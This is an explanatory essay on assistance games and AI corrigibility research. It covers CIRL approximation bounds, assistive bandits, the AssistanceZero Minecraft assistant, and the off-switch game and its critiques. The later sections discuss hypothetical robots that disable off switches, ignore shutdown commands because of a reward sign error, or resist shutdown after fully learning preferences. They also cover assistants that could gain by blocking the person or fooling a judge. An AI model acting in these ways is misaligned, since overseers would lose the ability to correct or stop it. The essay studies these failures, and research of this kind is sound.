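The figure of 63 per cent arises because the best code is hard to find. Suppose a person has ten signals, and her assistant can cook 200 dishes, each of which suits some of her thousand possible moods. The best code uses the ten dishes that together suit the most moods. She can't check every combination, but she could pick dishes one at a time, always taking the one that suits the most moods not yet covered. Each pick closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap to the best code's coverage. After ten picks,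 the gap is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of that coverage, so she is guaranteed about 65 per cent of it. With more signals, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

This works because a new entry in the code adds less when the code already has many entries. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every assistance game of the kind they study has this property, called *submodularity*. Their own method is more complicated because the preferences arrive one at a time, but it achieves the same fraction.

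They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains problems a computer can solve quickly using random choices. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The proof turns the dish problem into an assistance game, so a better learning algorithm would also solve a problem that has no efficient algorithm unless RP = NP.

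The limit applies to large games. With two drinks and two cups there are only 16 joint policies, and a computer can compare them all. With 20 actions for each player, the assistant alone has 20²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁶.

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the best code, so it also doesn't ensure that the assistant benefits the person. Suppose she earns 0.7 every morning by making her own drink, and the best possible help would raise this to 1. A pair that achieves 63 per cent of the best earns 0.63, which meets the guarantee but is less than she would earn alone. The algorithms may do better than their guarantee, but the paper contains no experiments.

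### One player holds still while the other adapts

Suppose the person with the two cups uses red for tea while her assistant reads red as coffee. After a failure, each adopts the other's code. She now uses red for coffee and the assistant reads it as tea, so they fail again. They will never agree if both keep switching, but if only the assistant switches, they agree after one failure.

The proof builds on this idea. The human runs a program that simulates a coordinator in charge of both players. The coordinator uses the human's preferences so far to choose a policy for each player, and the human follows hers. The assistant doesn't know its policy and has to discover it by trial and error. It keeps a separate learning program for each human action, which tries out responses and favours those that have recently brought high rewards.

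The pair's regret is then at most the sum of two main parts:

regret ≤ (the coordinator's own regret) + (the assistant's loss while catching up).

The second part depends on how often the coordinator changes policies. With p changes, the assistant's loss grows roughly as √(T × p). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a coordinator that changes policies only about √T times, so the loss grows roughly as √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

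The map agreed beforehand avoids most of this catching up. Whenever the coordinator changes policies, the human plays a prearranged random sequence of actions that means "new code follows", then spells out the assistant's new policy. With five actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 12 rounds and the policy takes five. The announcement is long so that she is very unlikely to play it by accident. But the players need one shared code before they can use this method to agree on another, and it is unknown whether they could reach the √T rate without a code agreed beforehand.

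### What the person would have to do

The assistant needs information only about its own actions and the rewards it receives, and a designer could use any learning algorithm that adapts to change quickly enough.

The human has the harder job. She has to know the reward for every pair of actions under every preference, remember all her past preferences, run the coordinator's optimisation and obey the result. In the faster version, she may also have to spend 17 mornings putting out cups unrelated to what she wants to drink. Milli and Dragan found that people don't always follow the model even in a much simpler teaching task. A program on her phone could run the algorithm for her, but it would need her preference every morning, and it could send that directly to the assistant instead.

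She would also need to be patient. With five actions for each player, the main term in the slower bound is 25 × T^(3/4), leaving out a logarithm and an unspecified constant. This falls below T, the most the pair could lose, only after about 390,000 rounds, or 107 years at ten rounds a day. Real pairs might learn much faster, since the bound covers the worst case and, according to the paper, its dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the first year with a household assistant.

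### When preferences react to what happened

The guarantee assumes that her preferences don't depend on what has already happened in the game. Real preferences often do, as when someone who has had coffee five days in a row wants tea.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to T. In the example with three drinks and two cups, each cup can lead to only one drink with a probability above one half, so there is always a drink that the pair will get right at most half the time. If she happens to want such a drink every morning, the pair averages at most ½. But over the whole period, at least one of the three drinks comes up no more than a third of the time. A fixed code that ignored that drink would have averaged at least ⅔, so the pair's regret is at least ⅙ per round, however long it learns.

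This comparison uses the full value of the best code. An average of ½ would still exceed 0.42, which is 63 per cent of ⅔. But with five drinks and four cups, the best code averages at least 0.8, and 63 per cent of that is about 0.506. The pair still averages at most ½, so even the weaker 63 per cent guarantee fails.

The proof needs at least three preferences and fewer human actions than preferences. It also lets the human's preferences change in the most damaging way possible, as if someone were choosing them to defeat the code. A person who tires of coffee isn't trying to defeat the code, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary changes of taste would be as harmful. But it does mean that a guarantee for real people would need some assumption about how their tastes respond to what they have been given.

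### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which the person doesn't yet know what she wants each morning. She likes either tea or coffee, but has tried neither. The drink she likes is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and she loses 0.1 whenever she makes a drink herself. A robot that assumes she already knows which she likes waits to see what she makes on the first day, then makes that drink every day. Her first choice was a guess, so she averages only 0.5 a day. Without the robot, she would soon have found the right drink and got 0.9 a day. A better robot makes drinks for her until she knows which she likes, lets her choose once, and then makes the drink she chose.

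*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in another bandit game. Each arm, or option, has a fixed average reward that neither player knows. In each round, the human asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another. The human then sees the reward, but the robot sees only which arm she asked for.

The main positive result is that the robot can help if the human asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. The robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. The trials keep improving her estimates, and the pair's average regret goes to zero.

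Without the trials, this can fail. Suppose she knows her usual tea is fairly good. A new blend is better on average, but her first cup of it is bad. She asks for the usual tea, the robot takes this as a settled preference, and she never tastes the new blend again. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some games, a robot that always pulls her most requested arm has a positive probability of getting stuck like this forever.

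They also found that people who learn badly alone can be the easiest to help. Suppose each drink is simply good or bad on a given day, and she follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*, asking for the same drink again if the last one was good and a different one if it was bad. Alone, she would abandon the best drink after every bad cup. But the robot can infer from each request exactly how good the last drink was, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards. The pair can then match the best possible learner.

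The opposite rule, asking for a different drink after a good one and the same drink after a bad one, is just as informative. If she follows it while the robot expects win-stay-lose-shift, the robot mistakes every success for a failure. Hadfield-Menell warns that in the worst case such a pair may minimise her reward, even though her requests reveal a great deal. One remedy is to let her choices take effect. Asking for a different drink after a good one then lowers her reward, which makes the opposite rule less attractive than win-stay-lose-shift.

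Chan and colleagues tested their ideas with simulated humans, using four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who already knows the best arm but sometimes slips. The change in total reward, compared with no robot, was:

| How the simulated human learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
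| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually asks for the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Asks for each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model of the human, the robot cut the regret of a human playing win-stay-lose-shift to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the near-optimal learner alone. The loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since a robot that just obeyed the human would have lost nothing. A robot that assumed the human already knew what she liked did harm in four cases out of five.

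*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the game to people who avoid risk. In this version the robot observes the rewards, so it doesn't have to infer them from the person's requests and can correct for their caution.

Real people don't all learn in the same way. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play six slot machines for 30 turns at a time, with suggestions from one of four programs. The programs saw the rewards, and the person always made the final choice. The two best programs had almost the same regret when they played alone, 22 and 23, but people did better with the first by an average of 6 points. A third program had a regret of 36 when it played alone, but it helped people about as much as the second.

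People switched to a program's suggestion only about 4 per cent of the time, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. Some participants explored widely at first and then settled on a favourite, and most of them scored best with the program that did the same. Others explored at a steady rate throughout, and nearly 40 per cent of them scored best with the third program, which explored in a similar way.

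## Building houses in Minecraft: assistance games with very many goals

The robots in the cooking games chose between a handful of recipes, so a computer could list every possible goal and check each one. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, then tested it with real people.

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block (including air). On each turn, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house she has to build. The assistant sees the blocks and her actions but not the blueprint, so the blueprint is θ. The two can't talk. An action that brings the building one step closer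 to the blueprint gets a reward of 1, and an action that takes it one step further away gets −1.

Very few of the 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements look like houses. The blueprints came from houses that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept separate houses for training and testing. An assistant can learn what houses tend to have in common, so it has less to find out than the number of arrangements suggests, but there are still too many possible goals to consider one by one.

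### Predicting the house and the builder

Once the person's way of playing is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent problem, a POMDP like the coordinator's in the original CIRL paper. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without predicting what will happen next. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden it learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

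Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it build slightly more. But the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might get more reward by keeping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Even with this change and an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block, it built only 7 per cent of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score. An assistant doesn't know what will earn reward or what the person will do, so the network has to predict both. From the history of the game so far, it estimates:

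- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- the total reward still to come;
- which of the assistant's own actions look most promising.

The first item requires 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, which are used in place of a belief over all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. They are enough to calculate the value of the next action because the reward counts each block separately. If there is a probability p that an empty position should hold stone, and it should otherwise stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

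The tree search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those with high estimated value and those it has rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out what the world would look like, and use the predicted house to estimate the reward.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, estimate the reward still to come from there, and use it to update the values of the actions that led to it.

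The assistant generally takes the action that the search tried most often. During training, the simulator has the true blueprint and records what the simulated person did, so the network can learn from its wrong predictions. The network also learns to select the actions that the search chose.

In tests on new houses, a simulated person working alone completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 block actions (placing or breaking a block). With AssistanceZero helping, the pair completed 80 per cent and the person needed only 158 actions. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. A version without memory contributed nothing, as one would expect if the network's memory serves as the robot's belief.

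### Eighteen games' worth of human behaviour

All this training requires a simulated person, and an assistant that has adapted to a bad imitation of people may be useless to real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared several ways of simulating a builder:

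| Simulated builder | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

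The builders that maximised reward built much too fast and predicted real people's actions badly. One of them, trained with PPO, approximates the noisily rational person assumed in most of the theory. The pure imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The best compromise used tree search to find useful actions while staying close to what the imitator would do, similar to how Cornelisse and Vinitsky kept their cars close to human driving.

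The assistants trained with reward-maximising builders performed worst when the researchers paired them with the other simulated builders. Most mismatched pairs still did better than the builder alone, whereas Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the wrong model usually did harm. One difference is that the people in Chan and colleagues' game were still learning what they liked, while a Minecraft builder can see the blueprint.

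### Comparison with imitation, and a test with people

The researchers also trained two assistants by methods that resemble the early stages of training a language model. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a builder would do next without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident, like software that autocompletes code. For the second, they trained this network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings, a step called supervised fine-tuning. With the best simulated builder, the results were:

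| Assistant | House completed | Block actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the methods had very different amounts of experience to learn from. The copying assistant had nine recorded games with a helper, while AssistanceZero had about 8 million steps of practice with a simulated builder. Turning a few recordings into as much practice as computing power allows is a real advantage of the approach. But the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would do with thousands of recorded helpers.

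In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told anything about their assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the copying assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

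The assistant's response to corrections particularly impressed participants. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for corrections, but an assistant that treats her actions as evidence about θ has a reason to behave this way. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent probability to the wall needing four rows and 30 per cent to it needing three, and that someone who wants three rows is ten times as likely to break a block in the fourth row as someone who wants four. If she breaks one, the probability of three rows rises to 81 per cent, and removing each of the other blocks in that row is now worth 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

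The assistant also dug out a foundation after watching the person mark its outline, and finished a roof while she worked on another part of the house. In both cases its work differed from hers, which would be hard to learn for an assistant that only predicts her next action.

These results show that an assistance game with a vast number of goals can produce an assistant that people find useful, which was in doubt because previous games had been so small. The results don't prove that the assistant is beneficial in Russell's sense, because nothing guarantees that the network's probabilities are correct, that the search finds the best action, or that a new user will resemble the five people in the recordings. A benefit averaged over 16 people is also a weaker claim than a benefit for every θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose own theorems provide guarantees, describe the algorithm as "empirically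 performant".

Mistakes in the game can also be undone. Misplacing a block lowers the reward by 1, but breaking it adds the 1 back, so a wrong guess wastes only time. An assistant that deletes a file or sends an email on a wrong guess may not be able to undo it, so it would need to be much surer before acting.

### Why not learn first and act later?

Assistance games combine working out what a person wants with acting on it. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this can make them work better than a simpler design in which one module works out what the person wants and another acts on the result. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the argument with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her because she is at the office.

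All three pies have the same crust, so the best plan is to make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. If the crust takes 40 minutes and the rest takes 50, she waits 50 minutes for the right pie. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can either guess the filling, with perhaps a one in three chance of being right, or wait until she gets home to start, in which case she waits 90 minutes. It can't plan to make the crust now and ask later, because its planning module doesn't account for information it will get in the future. Digging a foundation in Minecraft is like making the crust, because it is useful for many different houses.

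Shah gave two other advantages of combining planning and learning. First, the robot can ask only the questions that matter for what it is likely to do. A robot that only learns θ might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, which is part of her preferences but almost certainly irrelevant. Second, the combined robot can learn from her behaviour in the middle of a task. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl for that pie instead of waiting to help with the next one.

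The advantage comes from mixing learning with acting. If all communication must happen before the work starts, the two designs are equivalent. The argument also compares *optimal* robots, and Shah said that the paper did not address how to build one. The Minecraft experiment partly addresses this, although it compared assistance with imitators, not with robots that first learned a reward and then maximised it.

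### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will eventually replace RLHF for training language models. One objection to RLHF is that the people comparing a model's answers can be fooled, so RLHF may reward a model for merely seeming helpful. Another is that they usually compare single replies, so a confident guess can look better than a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer two messages later.

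They propose treating messages as actions in a game. Each conversation would start with a written task, shown to a language model playing the user but hidden from the assistant. At the end, another model would read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by fooling the user, and would have good reason to ask questions.

A language model trained with an assistance game could still gain by fooling the judge. In Minecraft the simulator compares the building with the blueprint block by block, but few requests to a language model have such an exact test of success. Programming is a promising exception, because the task can be a set of hidden tests that the code must pass. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, partly because it is hard to say whether a single step left is better than a step up. Shah points out that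 human feedback is a way to train a system, while assistance describes what the system does, so developers could use feedback to train a model that behaves like a player in an assistance game.

Researchers have begun to apply assistance games to language-model assistants. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends them to goals that people express in ordinary language and change as they talk. Its system keeps a list of hypotheses about what the user wants and updates it during the conversation. In three kinds of open-ended task, the system matched users' preferences better than one that relied on the conversation alone.

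*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) studies when an assistant should ask the user a question, using an assistance game in which asking is one of the assistant's actions. Suppose a user wants a table "next Friday", and the assistant is 80 per cent sure which Friday this means. If the right booking is worth 10 points and the wrong one −10, booking at once is worth 6 on average. Asking first secures 10, so the question is worth 4, and the assistant should ask it if interrupting the user loses fewer than 4 points. At 98 per cent certainty the question is worth only 0.4. The paper tests assistants on simulated users who differ from the assistant's model of them, which is a useful precaution because the Minecraft results depended heavily on the human model.

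*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to adjust to numerical penalties given in its instructions, so a developer can make it ask less often without retraining it.

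### Opening doors and stepping back

An assistant can also help without working out what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that it should increase her empowerment, or range of options. In one example, a person faces four closed doors. Door A is too small for her, and C and D lead to the same place. A robot that tries to infer her goal may open B when she wants C. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C, and has no reason to open the other two. If she could otherwise only stay where she was, she can now be in three places instead of one, which raises her empowerment by about 1.6 bits.

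*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version that looks more than one step ahead and argues that even a small error in an inferred reward can lead an assistant to do serious harm. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* also lists work by Ellis, Myers and colleagues on training language-model agents to empower people.

Besides the harm it can do to bystanders, empowerment is limited in how much it can help, because it avoids errors about θ by ignoring θ. Much of the help people want from an assistant closes off options they have already rejected. Empowerment might lead an assistant to clear a builder's path, but it gives no reason to finish her roof, since an empty plot leaves her more choices than a completed house.

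The Minecraft study counts it as a success when the person does less. For someone who is trying to learn, that can be the wrong measure. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach for drone racing that mixes an expert's commands with the learner's:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command.

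Here λ is the amount of help, from 0 for none to 1 for full control. An assistant rewarded only for a fast lap would keep λ high, and the learner might never learn to fly. Wang and colleagues therefore give the two players different rewards. The learner is rewarded for doing well with the help she is getting, while the coach is rewarded for how well she would do without it. The hidden θ is her skill, which changes as she succeeds and fails, so the coach sometimes has to let her make mistakes.

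They tested the coach on 33 people in a flight simulator. After 40 minutes of training, it had reduced lap times by an average of 27.9 per cent, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent for two other coaching methods.

Wang and colleagues say that coaching can't be an assistance game, because the players don't share a reward. That is true of their model, but someone who chooses to have a coach presumably wants to fly well alone, and her θ could include that wish. The robot would then share her long-term goal, but would find it hard to infer from her behaviour, because a learner who relies on the expert's commands behaves just like someone who only wants a fast lap.

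## The off switch, and robots that see more than the person

When the Minecraft assistant built a wall too high, the person broke one block and the assistant removed the rest. A hint like that might not be enough to correct a more powerful machine, and the last resort is to switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

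Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a robot in an assistance game would have the same reason. They found that it would rather leave the switch alone, as long as it is unsure what the person wants and she is good enough at judging its plans. Russell cites this analysis when he argues that people can be provably better off with a robot.

### A hotel room for Harriet

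In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the result with Robbie, a robot that books hotels for Harriet. Robbie has found a room but doesn't know how much she would like it at its price. As far as it can tell, the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Robbie can book at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her the plan and let her switch it off if she objects.

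Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits, and Harriet stops exactly those bookings that would be bad for her, 60 per cent of all bookings go ahead. These are worth 30 on average and the stopped ones are worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents.

In general, let U be the value of the robot's plan to the person, and let π(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is

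Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or shutting down, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never below zero if she allows every plan with a positive U and stops every plan with a negative one. If the robot is also unsure whether U is positive or negative, Δ is above zero, so waiting is better than either alternative.

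This holds even if the robot is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good. Harriet's decision reveals whether U is positive, and because waiting carries no penalty, a robot that maximises expected reward can't lower its expected reward by learning this before it acts. If Robbie waits, Harriet gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so she is never worse off than she would be without a robot. The game therefore meets the strict standard of benefit, which has to hold for every θ and not just on average.

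The off switch is useful to Robbie only because Harriet's use of it depends on what she wants. If random power cuts stopped half of all bookings, waiting to see whether one happened would be worth only 5. Robbie would have a reason to protect itself against power cuts, but not to stop Harriet from switching it off.

The proof assumes that Harriet knows what the booking is worth to her and never makes a mistake. It also assumes that asking her doesn't reduce her payoff, though in the example Robbie should book at once if the interruption would reduce it by more than 8. Finally, it assumes that her decision is the only further evidence Robbie can get, and that the game ends after one booking.

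### Mistaken vetoes

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability p, whatever the stakes. She then blocks a fraction p of the good bookings, which loses 18p on average, and allows a fraction p of the bad ones, which loses another 8p. Waiting is worth 18 − 26p, which is more than 10 only if p is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If she is wrong more often than that, Robbie should book without asking.

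People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If Harriet is noisily rational with λ = 0.1, she makes the wrong decision about 14 per cent of the time, but mostly when the booking hardly matters to her. Waiting is worth about 16.5 in this case. If she were wrong just as often whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth only 14.4.

For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

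Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply her willingness to allow the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and she can tell good plans from bad ones. The second is large if the robot's best guess is strongly for or against the plan and she often overrules it. For a car driving a toddler to preschool, the second term is larger, and according to the paper it would be irresponsible for the car to show its passenger a big red off switch.

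If the robot is certain about U, the first term disappears. Asking then can't help the robot, and any chance of a mistaken veto gives it a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a person's utilities from what she communicates. The paper confirms that if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. It concludes that designers should avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

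Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, though. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to its users, on average, when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A more uncertain robot deferred more readily but was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, summarizes their result as a need for a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

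### A sign error in the reward

A robot's uncertainty helps only if it is uncertain about the right things. Suppose a programmer forgets that a hotel booking can do harm, so Robbie thinks its value lies between 0 and 60. Robbie expects 30 from booking at once. If it allows a 1 per cent chance that Harriet will wrongly say no, it expects 29.7 from asking, so it books without asking. The true averages are 10 for booking at once and 17.7 for asking.

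*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which such an error makes a robot ignore a direct command. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the risky action at +54 when θ = 1.

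A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because its reward function favours that action whatever θ is. The human's orders can give it information about θ but not about the error. The combination of a faulty robot and θ = 1 occurs 5 per cent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is −1.05, so people would be better off without these robots. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as just another order.

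The theorem about Harriet doesn't cover this case because it concerns a robot with correct beliefs about what the reward depends on. Carey accepts that it would apply to a robot programmed without such errors, but an off switch is meant to protect people when other safeguards have failed.

Carey proposes programming the robot to obey shutdown commands without first working out whether it should. The human can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the faulty ones stop at 0, for an average of 0.9. The remedy requires one small part of the program to be correct instead of the whole model of human preferences.

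It can still fail if a faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the command works. Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward would make robots without the fault shut themselves down too. Another proposal, called *utility indifference*, is to give the robot exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have earned by carrying on. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

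*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown separately from the robot's task. In its version of the game, the robot can block a shutdown or cause one, and the aim is a robot that does neither but still works well when nobody is stopping it. The shutdown command acts as an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the task. (Non-Archimedean utilities, in the title, allow one consideration to outweigh any finite amount of another.)

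Both approaches give up part of the off-switch game's appeal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot could accept correction without a special rule about switches, because its goal was to help and it was uncertain whether its actions would do so. If designers also need such a rule, the theorem about uncertainty is not enough to make the robot safe.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

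Robbie waits for Harriet because she knows something it doesn't. Suppose it could instead read her old messages and work out exactly how much she would like the hotel. It could disable its switch, read the messages and then decide for itself, for an average of 18. This is as good as asking a Harriet who never makes mistakes and better than asking one who does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that other sources of information could have this effect.

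The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, has developed this into a general objection called the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to learn about them. Once it has learned all it can, its remaining uncertainty no longer affects its choices, and it acts like a machine with a fixed objective. A robot that foresees this may resist being shut down today because it expects to do better by its own standards after it has learned more.

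Making preferences impossible to learn would not solve the problem. The robot defers to Harriet only because her actions reveal what she wants. If they revealed nothing, her veto would have no value to the robot.

The natural reply is that a robot no longer needs Harriet's veto once it has correctly learned what she wants. If Robbie reads the messages correctly, Harriet gets the hotels she likes and avoids the others. The objection is therefore serious only if the robot can learn everything available to it and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute for general readers, gives the hypothetical example of an AI that was supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain only about which colour that is.

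Such a machine would have good reason to ask questions, and it might seem cooperative at first. If somebody reached for its off switch, it would conclude that it had the paperclips' colour wrong. It could never conclude that people didn't want paperclips, because its prior assigned that zero probability. Carey's faulty robot makes the same kind of mistake immediately, whereas this one could behave well for years.

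Supporters of assistance games can answer that this is a reason to give the robot a broader prior, and Russell's claim about benefit already depends on what the prior allows. With a prior that included the truth, the robot could learn from an attempted shutdown that its whole project was unwelcome. But nobody knows how to write such a prior for everything people care about, and anyone who could would have much less need for an off switch. Uncertainty still seems useful while a robot has a lot to learn and can't predict what it will conclude, but it would be unwise to rely on uncertainty for a machine that can predict its own conclusions.

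### When disobedience helps

Making robots do as they are told might avoid these problems, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can also reduce the reward they earn. In the paper's model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by always obeying.

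A robot with a correct model of the person provably never has a negative advantage if it chooses the best action for the mean of its updated belief about θ. Such a robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives bad orders, it can learn from the pattern of her orders which ones to ignore. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by ignoring them, but the longer it takes to learn.

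Suppose Harriet has ordered coffee on nine mornings and orders tea on the tenth. Robbie assumes that she has one favourite drink, that both drinks were equally likely to be her favourite before the first order, and that she orders the wrong one a tenth of the time. After ten orders, the odds that she prefers coffee are 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1, so Robbie makes coffee. If she misspoke, she'll be pleased. But if she ordered tea because she has a sore throat, Robbie has made the wrong drink with almost complete confidence, because its model doesn't include that reason for ordering tea.

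Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. So when designers aren't sure whether people care about a feature, it is safer to include it in the robot's model.

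The paper also suggests a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot chooses the θ that makes the orders it has received most probable, without using a prior. With suitable limits on θ, this robot follows a person's first order whenever some θ in its model would make that order the best one. So the robot can obey for a trial period and check how often it would have followed an order if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, the person probably cares about something the model leaves out, and the robot should keep obeying.

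With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But Carey points out that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction if it has other kinds. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

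### Robots that don't value learning

The theorem also depends on how the robot makes decisions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI that is uncertain about our preferences might still not defer to us. It might not value learning, or it might value it but not be certain to learn what we actually prefer.

Whether a robot values free information depends on its decision rule. Suppose Robbie judged each option by its median outcome instead of its average. Booking at once has a median of 10. Waiting for a Harriet who never makes mistakes also has a median of 10, because her veto only turns losses into zeros and half of the outcomes are still above 10. If she has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, the median for waiting falls to about 9.5, so Robbie books without asking.

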